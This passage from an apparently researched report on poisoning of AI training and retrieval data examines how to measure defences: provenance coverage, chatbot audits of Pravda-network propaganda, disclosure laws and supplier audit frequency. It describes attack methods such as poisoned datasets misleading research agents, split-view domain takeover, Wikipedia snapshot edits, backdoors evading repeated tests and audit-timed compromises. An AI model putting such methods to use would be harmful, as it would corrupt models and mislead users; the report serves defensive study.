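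More critical instructions made the attack less effective but did not clearly improve detection. With the longest and most critical prompts, 27% of runs reached a poisoned conclusion, against 61% with the shortest, partly because the agents retrieved the dataset in 77% of runs instead of 91%. The detection rate was 6% with the critical prompts and 3% with the short ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A fall in attack success is therefore weak evidence that a system has become better at detecting poisoned data.

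The researchers then tested two countermeasures in another 450 runs. One was an instruction to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The other combined that instruction with a provenance audit of five checks. For the audit, the agent looked for credible papers that used the dataset, examined its downloads and other signs of popularity, checked for statistical anomalies, compared it with related datasets, and considered whether someone might have manipulated it.

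| Condition (150 runs each) | Agent used the poisoned dataset | Full or partial attack success | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt only | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Scientist instruction | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Scientist instruction and provenance audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the audit, the rate of full success fell from 16.7% with the scientist instruction alone to zero in 150 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The agents still used the poisoned data in 40% of runs, so the audit was more reliable at reducing harm than at keeping the data out. In three runs (2%), the audit advised against using a legitimate dataset.

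Records of origin may not account for the whole improvement, because the audit also included statistical tests and an explicit warning about poisoning. The two checks most strongly associated with a high-risk verdict were the comparison with related datasets and the search for anomalies, and neither requires a record of origin. However, the agents based their verdicts on the five checks, so the association shows which checks influenced them most. Those may not be the checks that best distinguish poisoned data from clean data.

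An attacker who knew about the audit could also prepare for it. Three of the four platforms count the owner's own downloads, so an attacker could easily make a dataset look popular. Using several agents is an inexpensive improvement, since they tended to miss different cases. Flagging a dataset if any of the three agents flagged it raised detection under the audit from 77% to 96%, though this would probably raise false alarms too.

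The 84% retrieval rate may not carry over to ordinary use. The agents had instructions to use a supplied search tool first, although Gyevnár and colleagues think this had little effect because the tool returned many other datasets. All five topics were also social questions on which experts disagree, and agents may be harder to mislead where the facts are better established.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

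The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, brought it wide attention in March 2025 with the report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). According to the report, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time.

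The number of articles shows how much the network planted, but not how much of it chatbots fetch. Auditors also can't calculate contamination by store, because the store is effectively the web. Instead, they ask chatbots questions and classify the answers, and their results range from 5% to 71%.

Several of these audits cover Russian sources beyond the Pravda network. In *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, counted citations of Russian state-attributed media. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a study by another think tank, Demos, of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a small test by the German broadcaster NDR. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence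 LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), examines topics with little or no mainstream coverage. A peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeated some of NewsGuard's questions.

| Audit | What the auditors asked | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims in three styles, 10 chatbots, 450 answers | Repeated the claim | 33% |
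| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Supported the claim | 5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Same answers | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, 4 chatbots | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
| NDR, reported by Centrum.cz | 30 queries | Named Pravda as a source | 7% |
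| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 3,000 answers from five models | Supported or amplified the organisation's claims | About 17% |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage, 128 answers from each of two models | Repeated contested or false claims | 70% and 71% |

The auditors chose questions that were likely to draw out Russian propaganda, so none of these figures measures the share of all chatbot answers that contain it. The results also depend on how the questions were worded. According to UNITED24 Media, NewsGuard asked about each claim in an innocent, a leading and a malign style, so a third of its prompts imitated someone who wanted disinformation. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that ISD found Russian sources more often in answers to biased and malicious questions.

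The gap between 33% and 5% is the hardest to explain, because both audits concerned the Pravda network and took place within a few months of each other. The peer-reviewed audit criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, not publishing all its prompts, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for refutations, which made up 48% of answers according to the AI Incident Database, so the last criticism must concern how NewsGuard classified particular answers. Outsiders can't check this without the answers and the classification rules.

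The two audits' results are much closer for citations. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of 450 answers (12%) linked to false stories on Pravda sites. In the peer-reviewed audit, 34 of 416 answers (8%) cited the network. All 34 came from ten narrow prompts, five of them NewsGuard's own, and the citation rate on those ten was 11%. The chatbots therefore seem to have fetched Pravda pages about equally often in both audits. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the chatbots used those pages and how the auditors classified the answers, although the audits also covered different sets of chatbots.

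### Citing a source and endorsing it

Counting citations of propaganda sites and counting endorsements of their claims can rank chatbots differently, because a chatbot can cite a site to debunk it or repeat its claim without citing anything. In the peer-reviewed audit, Microsoft's Copilot produced almost all the Pravda citations, but Google's Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims.

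Only 4 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda did so to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The rest presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which arguably gives a fabricated story too much credit.

Answers that use a source's claims without attributing them need a separate category. Demos found that about 17% of answers supported the sanctioned organisation's claims, 52% refuted them, and 31% used them without saying where they came from. The failure rate is 17% if only open support counts as failure, and about 48% if unattributed use counts too.

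When a chatbot endorses a false claim without citing a source, auditors also can't be sure whether the chatbot retrieved the claim, learned it in training or made it up. They could narrow this down by asking the same question with web search switched off. If the false claim disappears, retrieval is the likely source.

The number of answers can make an audit look larger than it is. The 416 answers in the peer-reviewed audit came from 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times. Repeating prompts helps measure a chatbot's consistency, and Gemini's answers to the same prompt disagreed 17% of the time on whether to support the claim. But testing more claims would give a better estimate of how often this kind of material misleads chatbots.

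### Data voids

In the peer-reviewed audit, answers cited Pravda sites when the prompt closely matched a story that only those sites had covered. No answers about widely debunked claims cited them. The audit attributes the citations to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. It concludes that there is little evidence of "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence language models.

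This fits the benchmark results, in which PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 3% as correct passages became more plentiful. GDI's figures of about 70% are plausible because its auditors deliberately chose topics with few reliable passages.

But data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation. An attacker can look for a void and fill it, or invent an event that no reliable source will have covered. According to the peer-reviewed audit, some voids may be artificial. Whatever the cause, an operator would learn more from separate results for well-covered and thinly covered topics than from one average.

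### Time from planting to removal

For retrieved data, the measured time should run from when the system can first fetch the poisoned item until it can no longer fetch any copy. In a real poisoning, the operator usually has to reconstruct the start time from its index records, so it needs to keep old versions of the index.

An operator can't delete a source on the open web, only stop its system from using it. GDI suggests an exclusion list of sites linked to hostile states, updated as new ones appear. The operator could then measure how long after appearing each new site is added to the list, but blocking a site does not necessarily remove its claims.

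According to The Decoder, a NewsGuard follow-up found that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK. The time to removal had therefore ended if measured by website, but not if measured by claim.

Even the removal of the websites is uncertain. The peer-reviewed audit ran on 22 April 2025, after Copilot had supposedly stopped quoting Pravda, yet nearly all of the Pravda citations it found came from Copilot. Microsoft may have blocked only some of the sites, or NewsGuard's questions may not have prompted Copilot to cite the ones that remained. An operator should therefore keep asking a fixed set of questions about each false claim, plus some reworded versions, and treat the claim as removed only when it has stayed out of the answers for a stated period.

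Deleting a poisoned dataset does not correct work that has already used it. If a research agent used the dataset and a scientist published the result, other agents may retrieve the paper as independent support for the false finding. The operator can also use the retrieval log to trace which reports used the dataset and warn the people who relied on them.

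## Provenance coverage: what is counted and how much is known

An investigator can trace a poisoned dataset only if someone recorded where the data came from and where it went. Provenance coverage is the share of data with an adequate record of this kind. To calculate it, a company has to choose what makes a record adequate and which unit to count. Depending on these choices, coverage for the same data can be almost zero or 100%.

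### Choosing the numerator and the denominator

The easiest standard to meet is a declared source, such as a web address or a seller's name. A traceable history is stricter because it also shows who has held the data and what they did to it. RAND's *Data Provenance* uses a definition of this type from IBM, which covers the data's origins and its path through each process and transformation. A company can also require a signature on the record, or count only signatures that somebody has checked. A signature doesn't guarantee a traceable history, since a supplier can sign a file without knowing where its contents came from.

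Provenance coverage can be measured as a share of datasets, documents or tokens. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 datasets. Of these, 950 are small collections of books with signed records, and they hold 5% of the tokens. The other 50 are web crawls that hold the rest, and the company's only record for them is the web address of each page. Coverage by signed records alone is 95% of datasets but 5% of tokens. If web addresses also count as adequate records, coverage is 100% by either measure.

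The small datasets contain 500,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, and the crawls contain a billion pages of 950 tokens each. The small datasets and ten of the crawls have a full history. Staff have checked the signatures on 190 of the small datasets.

| What counts as an adequate record | By dataset | By document | By token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared source | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traceable history | 96% | 20% | 24% |
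| Signature | 95% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Checked signature | 19% | 0.01% | 1% |

The company could publish any of these figures as its provenance coverage, and all of them would be true.

Datasets are the weakest unit for measuring provenance coverage because they have no standard size. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. Many belong to larger collections, and one of these, Flan, could count as a single dataset or as 450. Another, xP3x, accounts for a quarter of the datasets in the audit but about 95% of the example dialogues.

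Counting tokens is better, but the company also has to decide whether to count the tokens it stores or the tokens the model trains on. Developers often repeat their best sources in training. If the model in the example trains on the books four times and the web pages once, signed data makes up 17% of its training tokens, although it is only 5% of the stored tokens. For a retrieval store, an operator could similarly weight each passage by how often the system retrieves it.

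Even high coverage by token can leave plenty of room for an attack. At 99.9% coverage, a trillion-token corpus contains a billion tokens without an adequate record, about 2,400 times the total length of the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a simple backdoor in the pre-training experiments. A company should therefore publish the amount of unrecorded data as well as the share.

### Long chains and incomplete lists

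Mahari and colleagues point out that widely used collections often have a long lineage. Someone scrapes or generates the text, someone else annotates it, and others repackage it, sometimes several times and with a new licence. A record of only the latest step may name a well-known publisher even though the original source is unknown. If a dataset has been through four steps and each has a 90% chance of an adequate record, the chance that all four do is only about 66%, assuming the gaps are independent.

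The denominator can also be incomplete. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the precision of a developer's list of training data (whether the developer used everything on the list) from its recall (whether the list includes everything the developer used). The same two ratios are used to measure poison filters.

Suppose the company in the example has records for all 1,000 of its listed datasets, but an engineer also added 20 unlisted ones. The reported coverage is still 100%, although an auditor would most want to examine the unlisted datasets. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to check that a list is complete without knowing which missing items to test for.

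An outsider cannot easily check a list of training sources by questioning the model. A model can learn from a document without ever reproducing it, and the same text may appear in several sources. Some facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether the people in the data gave their consent.

### How companies make and check records

Hashes can verify only exact copies, but developers process almost everything they collect. Removing a menu from a web page changes its hash, so the original hash can't verify the cleaned text. The developer needs a hash of the page before cleaning, a hash of the result, and a record of the software and settings used. An auditor can then repeat the cleaning and check that the output matches.

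The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests content-addressed storage, which derives a file's address from its contents, usually by hashing them. Changing the file changes its address, so a record that points to the old address cannot silently start referring to the new version.

A sender signs a file with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. The recipient also has to know whose key it is, because a valid signature from a stranger's key is of little use. Anyone who steals a supplier's secret key can sign poisoned data in the supplier's name.

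Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for recording how software was built. Level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and level 3 requires that service to have stronger protection against forgery. The same idea suits data processing, with a run of the cleaning software taking the place of a build. The record can show that a particular version of a filter turned one file into another, but not that the original file was sound. A high level for the output also does not indicate the level of the inputs.

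An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that make up an AI system. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats originally designed for ordinary software, now have fields for models and datasets. RAND lists the CycloneDX version as a ready-made option. A company with these lists can quickly search hundreds of systems for a compromised dataset. But the maker of the system usually fills in the list, and software that checks the format cannot verify that the entries are true.

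The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has written a standard set of fields for a dataset's source, provenance and use, and the standards body OASIS is developing it further. Common fields would make it easier to compare suppliers. Without them, one supplier might record the original author as the "source" while another records the website where it downloaded the file, so their coverage figures would measure different things.

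| Type of record | What a successful check shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone computed the hash | Whether it was already poisoned |
| Signature | The holder of a key approved this exact file | Whether the holder examined it, and whether someone stole the key |
| SLSA-style build record | A stated process turned stated inputs into this output | Whether the inputs were sound |
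| AI bill of materials | The maker declared these components | Whether the list is complete and true |
| Data & Trust Alliance fields | The supplier described the data in standard terms | Whether the description is true |

None of these records shows that a developer trained only on the listed data. Shen and colleagues discuss some possible ways to check this as directions for research. A developer could commit to a dataset before training by publishing a code computed from it, and later prove cryptographically that every training step used only that data. Data owners could also hide unique markers in their text and test whether a model has learned them. If a model has learned a marker from a source the developer didn't list, that would be strong evidence that the list is incomplete. It is difficult to make markers that survive data cleaning and that a developer cannot find and remove.

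### What measurements of coverage have found

The 2023 audit by Mahari and colleagues shows that measured coverage depends on how thoroughly researchers search for records. More than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were "Unspecified". The researchers then searched the original papers, repositories and dataset pages for licences the creators had stated, which reduced the unspecified share to 30%. Measured coverage would therefore have been below 30% using the hosting sites alone and 70% after the full search.

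Many of the existing records were wrong. Of the Hugging Face licences the researchers analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and the site's version was often more permissive. A coverage measure that checks only whether a field is filled in would count these licences as covered.

The audit has limits as evidence about data integrity. A licence covers permission to use the data, so a dataset can have a correct licence but an unknown origin. The 30% seems to give every dataset equal weight. Assuming one licence per dataset, the datasets with unspecified licences could hold less than 5% of the dialogues or more than 95%, depending on whether they include the very large xP3x collection. The figures are also three years old, and developers have released many datasets since.

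Documentation of finished models is patchy too. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, a document that describes a model and its intended use. Even those cards may contain little or nothing about training data. The figure also counts all models equally, regardless of how widely they are used, so coverage weighted by downloads could be quite different.

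*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose to the public. Twelve of its 100 indicators concern how a company acquires its data, and the companies met 31% of these on average. Another five concern the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages, and the average was 15%. These percentages count indicators met, so they do not show what share of their data the companies have records for.

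Eight of the 13 companies met none of the indicators on data properties, so they had not adequately disclosed the size of their training data. Without the size, nobody outside the company can calculate coverage by token. AI21 Labs met 92% of the acquisition indicators and none of the property indicators. An outsider could learn a lot about where its data came from but not how much there was.

Under the index, companies need to name only the five largest sources of each type of data. This limit is a reasonable way to get answers from companies that had previously disclosed nothing, but it makes the index a poor measure of data integrity. An attacker could poison a small website that contributes 250 pages, and that website would never appear among the five largest sources.

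Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data. A company with a low score may therefore have excellent private records but withhold them out of legal caution. Disclosure is possible, though, since IBM met every indicator on both subjects.

The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some companies withdrew information they had previously published, but the researchers also replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter and assessed a different set of companies. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that the industry as a whole became less open.

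### The European Union's training-data summary

Legal disclosure rules could partly solve the comparison problem by making every company count the same thing. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content using an official template. The template has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, web crawls, user data, synthetic data and other sources, and covers how the provider processed the data.

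The template counts web-crawled data by domain. A provider has to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. A small or medium-sized company can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If each crawled a million domains, a large provider would list 100,000 and a small company would list 1,000, or 0.1%.

The listed domains might still account for most of the text, because a few sites are very large and most are small. Coverage of only 10% by domain could then be high by token. The omissions matter more for poisoning, because a lapsed domain that an attacker buys cheaply is likely to be a small one, so it could be in the training data without appearing in the summary. Even if it does appear, its name does not show which pages the provider collected or whether they later changed.

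As Blankvoort and colleagues explain, the EU wanted the rule to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It was not meant for detecting poisoned data, and the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A list of large domains can help a publisher find out whether a developer used its site, but it doesn't show a security team whether the developer used one particular page.

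The duty to publish summaries of training data began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers have until August 2027 for models already on the market. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found four that followed the template, for models from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March 2026, the researchers reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers still had not published any.

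The researchers also assessed a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which had a similar structure to the template. They scored each document on up to 242 points, giving full, half or no credit for each. The Swiss summary scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's scored 33% and 25%, a difference that a count of published documents would miss. Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

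These scores measure the quality of a document. Bria AI's summary scored 95% for usefulness partly because the company reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail. The researchers worked from the published documents, so a high score does not confirm that the company trained on the data it listed.

The early search is weak evidence about compliance today because it was done before the EU could penalise anyone. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and that the EU's AI Office can now demand technical documentation, order corrections and impose fines. The office sent its first reported formal requests to leading laboratories on 24 August. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes these as requests about security practices and does not mention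 training summaries.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the data were collected, any cleaning, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

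The law's unit is the dataset, but it defines the denominator loosely. Developers can give the number of data points in general ranges, and when Mondaq wrote, neither the law nor any official guidance specified how detailed a high-level summary must be. Shen and colleagues attribute this vagueness to amendments to the bill. An earlier version required "a description" of the data, but lawmakers weakened this after companies objected that the bill was technically impractical and threatened trade secrets.

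OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted disclosures about their training data. OpenAI's is short and lists broad categories such as publicly available data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to its Gemini models. Anthropic posted the most detailed of the three and tried to address every requirement. Another developer, xAI, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech.

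A company that names "publicly available data" meets the easiest standard for declaring a source for perhaps most of its corpus, but nobody could use that description to find a particular website, let alone a poisoned page. The posted documents are therefore good evidence that companies will respond to a broad disclosure rule, but we can learn very little from them about the companies' provenance coverage.

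Companies that had not published an EU summary by March 2026 did respond to the California law, possibly because its vague wording makes it easier to satisfy. They may also have been waiting for EU enforcement to begin. A rule that demands more detail would be more useful if companies complied, but it would give them more reason to delay or sue.

Both rules rely on the developer's description of its data. Shen and colleagues distinguish such descriptions from access to the data itself, which could mean seeing all of it, seeing a sample, or asking whether it includes a particular document. Only access would let an outsider check the description against the data, but it would be more expensive and could expose personal information and trade secrets.

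### Poisoned pages with perfect records

An attacker's page can have an accurate record of its address, capture time and hash, with a valid signature that an auditor has checked. It then counts towards coverage at every standard in the earlier table. The record can help only if the company uses it to judge the source. RAND mentions signals such as citation counts and the author's institution, and a company could also check whether a domain had recently changed owners. These checks would catch some careless attackers, but would miss one who edits a respected site or patiently builds up a new one. They would also reject honest pages by unknown authors.

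More detailed records would help with the Wikipedia attack, in which someone edits a page just before a snapshot and a volunteer soon reverses the edit. Recording only the page's address doesn't help, because the address now leads to the clean version. If the record includes the revision number, the company can check the page's later history and discard any revision that editors reversed within, say, a week, though this catches only poison that a volunteer noticed.

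### Pages that change after listing

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys domains on a dataset's published list of web addresses and replaces their pages before developers download them. Provenance coverage measured by declared source stays at 100%, because every item still has a listed address.

A hash check detects every change to a page, but it cannot distinguish attacks from ordinary edits. Suppose a list contains 100 million addresses, 20% of the pages have changed for innocent reasons, and an attacker has replaced another 250. A strict hash check rejects all 250 poisoned pages along with 20 million harmless ones. Its poisoning detection rate is 100%, its false positive rate is 20%, and its precision is about 1 in 80,000.

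Losing a fifth of the pages may be acceptable to a developer who has plenty of data. The publisher could instead distribute the stored pages themselves, which avoids the problem of later changes but takes far more storage and may raise copyright issues.

### Sound data without a record

Old or informal datasets often lack provenance records. For example, a university might have a collection of folk tales that a researcher typed up decades ago without noting the sources. Nobody has tampered with the collection, but it has zero coverage under any standard that requires more than the university's name.

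A company that treats missing provenance as a sign of poison will discard a lot of good data. In the example with 1,000 datasets, rejecting everything without a signature would discard 95% of the tokens. Some kinds of data may also be lost more than others. Mahari and colleagues found that datasets whose licences restrict commercial use contain more creative tasks and more text in less widely used languages. That finding concerns restrictive licences, not missing provenance, but it shows how selecting data by its documentation can change what a model learns.

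A stricter standard makes more sense for smaller datasets, where each item has more influence. Requiring a checked signature for each of 10,000 fine-tuning examples could be practical, but requiring one for each of a billion web pages would rule out most of the web. Reporting coverage separately for each training stage would prevent a huge, well-documented crawl from hiding a poorly documented fine-tuning set, or the reverse.

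### Synthetic data and the models behind it

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. A record that doesn't identify the generating model omits the most important part of the data's origin, even if it shows when the company generated the data and that no outsider has touched it since. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that a model can pass on hidden traits through text that appears unrelated to them, so checking the text is no substitute for knowing which model wrote it.

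An adequate record of synthetic data would need at least the generating model's name, its exact version, the instructions it received, and any filtering of its output. The California law, as Mondaq summarises it, covers only whether a developer used synthetic data generation. The EU template has fields for the models that generated the data, but they are easy to fill in badly. Hugging Face's otherwise good summary left one of them out and put its contents in the next.

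Naming the model that generated the data leaves the data's provenance partly unknown, because that model also learned from data of unknown quality. The same problem affects any model built on another. SpeakLeash's summary describes its Bielik model as a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral. The Transparency Index assessed a different Mistral model, and the company met none of the indicators on data acquisition or data properties. A developer in SpeakLeash's position could have perfect records of its own data and still know almost nothing about most of the data its model learned from.

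The Coalition for Secure AI also wants developers to document the provenance of earlier models, including those whose outputs a new model is trained to imitate. A company could report the share of its synthetic tokens that it can trace to an exact model version, and the share of those models whose own training data is adequately documented. The second figure would often be close to zero for models from outside suppliers, which would be useful for a buyer to know.

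### Tracing and recall after an incident

Supporters of provenance records can accept all of these cases and reasonably reply that the records are still useful after poisoning is discovered. Batch numbers on food do not prevent contamination, but they let a company find and recall the other jars from a batch when someone falls ill. Records of training data could similarly help developers find and remove other data from the same source as a poisoned page.

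Suppose a security researcher reports that a website has been serving poisoned text since May. A company that recorded the address and date of every page it collected can find its copies in minutes and list the datasets that include them, the models trained on those datasets, and the products that use those models. Without these records, the company would have to search every corpus it has kept and could not check the ones it has deleted, so it might have to treat all its recent models as suspect.

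This argument supports recording more information than most coverage figures require. The company needs to know which pages a crawl contains, so a dataset-level entry such as "web crawl, June" would not help. It also needs to trace each page forwards to every model that used it, but many provenance records only trace a dataset back to its source.

Exact records also miss altered copies. If the attacker's text has spread to other websites in slightly different words, a search by address or hash will find only the original. Shen and colleagues note the same problem in copyright inspections, where a search for matching strings can miss paraphrases and translations. The company would also need to search by meaning, then have people review the results.

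Once a company has found the affected models, it could in principle repair them by going back to a checkpoint saved before the model read any poisoned text and repeating the training from there. This might save a lot of money if the poison came from one dataset used late in training, but it would save almost nothing if 250 poisoned pages were scattered at random through the run, because on average the first would appear after only about 0.4% of it.

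Tracing would also help people outside the company, particularly those who build products on its models. If they could ask whether a model's training data included a given page, they could find out whether a newly reported attack affects them. An attacker could ask the same question to confirm that a planted page had got into the training data, so a developer might restrict queries to customers and trusted researchers, or answer them only for pages already reported as poisoned.

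Staff who trace 100 random documents back to their origin, as suggested earlier, could also rehearse a recall by trying to list, within a day, every dataset, model and product that used each one. The share of documents they trace completely would be more useful than the share of datasets with a signed record. In the example with 1,000 datasets, almost all the sampled documents would be web pages, so a company that had signed its 950 small datasets but neglected its crawls would get a very low score.

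## Supply-chain audit frequency

Supply-chain audit frequency is the number of audits of a stated depth per supplier, dataset or component in a stated period. The audits assess how well a supplier protects its data, which a company may not know even if it knows exactly which supplier provided a dataset.

Suppose a company with 50 suppliers reports 200 audits for last year. Of these, 180 were questionnaires that suppliers filled in about themselves, 15 were document reviews and five were technical tests. The average frequency is 4 audits per supplier per year if everything counts, 0.4 if questionnaires are excluded, and 0.1, or one every ten years, if only technical tests count.

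An average can also hide suppliers that nobody audits, since all five technical tests might have been of the same supplier. The company should therefore report what share of its suppliers it audited at each depth and the longest time any supplier has gone without an audit.

### What counts as an audit

Audit depth describes what kind of evidence the auditor examines, how much of it, and how independently of the supplier the auditor obtains it. The table shows four common types of check.

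| Check | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier answers questions about itself | Anything the supplier doesn't know or conceals |
| Document review | The auditor reads policies, logs and certificates | Rules that staff do not follow |
| Re-hash | Software compares files with hashes computed earlier | Poison that was there from the start |
| Technical test | The auditor samples the data, plants poison to test the filter, or tries to gain access to the storage | Attacks unlike the ones tested |

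Re-hashing is useful, but companies should count it separately from audits. Software can re-hash a dataset every night, so a company that counted each run as an audit could report 365 audits per dataset per year.

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has some of the clearest rules on audit depth. Its *Persistent Validation and Assessment* bars assessors from relying on screenshots or other static output as evidence, unless they are evaluating the process that produces it. Assessors must also check that staff consistently follow a procedure, not just that a document describes it. A buyer could apply the same rules to a data supplier by watching it run its poison filter on a batch the buyer chose.

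An audit count should distinguish between audits by the supplier's own staff, the buyer and an independent firm. It should also specify whose audits it includes. If five customers each audit a supplier once a year, the supplier can truthfully report five audits a year, but each customer has done only one.

The company must also decide how far down the supply chain to audit. A data seller may use outside annotators, who use software that someone else maintains. If only direct suppliers count, a company that audits each of them every year has a perfect record, even if it has never examined the businesses those suppliers depend on.

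### Monitoring and certification

An audit has a beginning and an end, and compares a supplier with stated requirements. Continuous monitoring runs checks repeatedly, usually with software. It can react much faster than an audit, but it covers only what someone has programmed it to check.

Audits and automated monitoring work well together when auditors examine the monitoring itself. Under FedRAMP's rules, assessors check whether a provider's automated checks are effective and cover everything on its list of resources. If the checking process fails, the provider must treat the failure as a security vulnerability. This is sensible because a monitor that has stopped working produces no alarms, which can be mistaken for a lack of problems.

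Certification is a formal statement that an organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a standard for the bodies that certify AI management systems, classifies it as a third-party conformity assessment. Certification depends on audits, but a buyer who collects a supplier's certificate has not carried out another audit. A company that receives certificates from 40 suppliers and records 40 audits is counting other people's work without knowing how thorough those audits were.

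A supplier's certificate may also leave out AI-specific risks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends in its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* checking whether a supplier's assurance reports covered these risks. A supplier could be certified for excellent controls over office laptops and customer passwords without any check on the people who label its data.

### How long a compromise lasts

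A simple model shows how audit frequency and depth affect the time to discovery. Suppose an attacker compromises a supplier at a random moment and the compromise lasts until an audit finds it. Audits take place every T years, and each independently has probability p of finding the compromise.

The next audit is on average T/2 years away. On average it takes 1/p audits to catch the compromise, so after that next audit there are a further 1/p − 1 intervals of T years. The expected delay is therefore:

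T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Audit interval | Chance of catching the compromise each time | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20% | 4.5 years |
| Three months | 20% | 1.1 years |
| One year | 90% | 0.6 years |
| Three months | 90% | 0.15 years, or about 8 weeks |
| One week | 1% | 1.9 years |

In this example, one deep audit a year works better than four shallow ones, although the company with four would report a higher audit frequency. An annual audit needs about a 62% chance of success to match quarterly audits with a 20% chance each. Weekly checks that almost never catch anything do worse than either.

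Some delays are much longer than the average. If each annual audit has a 20% chance of detecting a compromise, about a third of compromises survive the first five audits. Annual audits that catch every compromise still leave an average delay of six months, so frequency matters once audits are good.

An attacker who knows the schedule can strike just after an audit and have a full interval before the next one. This raises the expected delay to T/p, or five years instead of 4.5 in the first row. Unannounced audits remove this advantage.

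The formula is hard to use mainly because companies rarely know p. They could estimate it with a seeded test at a supplier, with the management's agreement. If the auditors find 4 out of 20 planted faults, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. The expected delay with annual audits could then be from 1.8 to 17 years. Even this wide range is more informative to a buyer than the number of audits.

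### Audits that repeat the same mistake

The formula assumes that an audit's chance of catching the compromise doesn't depend on whether earlier audits missed it. This is often false, because an auditor who uses the same checklist each year tends to miss the same things.

Suppose a checklist always catches 20% of the possible types of compromise and never catches the other 80%. Its average success rate is 20%, as in the first row of the table, but repeating it doesn't help with the types it misses. Moving from annual to quarterly audits cuts the average detection delay from six months to six weeks, but only for the types the checklist can catch.

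The error can be large even if every type has some chance of discovery. If half of all compromises have a 39% chance of discovery at each audit and half have a 1% chance, the average is 20%. With annual audits, using that average in the formula gives an expected delay of 4.5 years, but the actual expected delay is about 51 years because the harder half take so long to discover. Using an average p always understates the delay when some compromises are harder to catch than others.

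Repeated tests are even less informative for AI models. In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, Grzelak, Olive and Pande describe how Google tests its AI systems. They warn that a few favourable results in a row give less assurance for a model than for ordinary code, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Tests on a sample of inputs also cannot rule out bad behaviour on an input designed by an attacker. A backdoored model could pass the same test every quarter for years if the test never includes the trigger.

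Varying the audit method is more useful than repeating the same one. Suppose one kind of audit catches half of all compromises and a different kind catches the other half. A company that runs four audits a year, all of the first kind, never finds the second half. If it still runs four a year but alternates between the two kinds, each kind takes place every six months, and the company finds all compromises with an average delay of three months.

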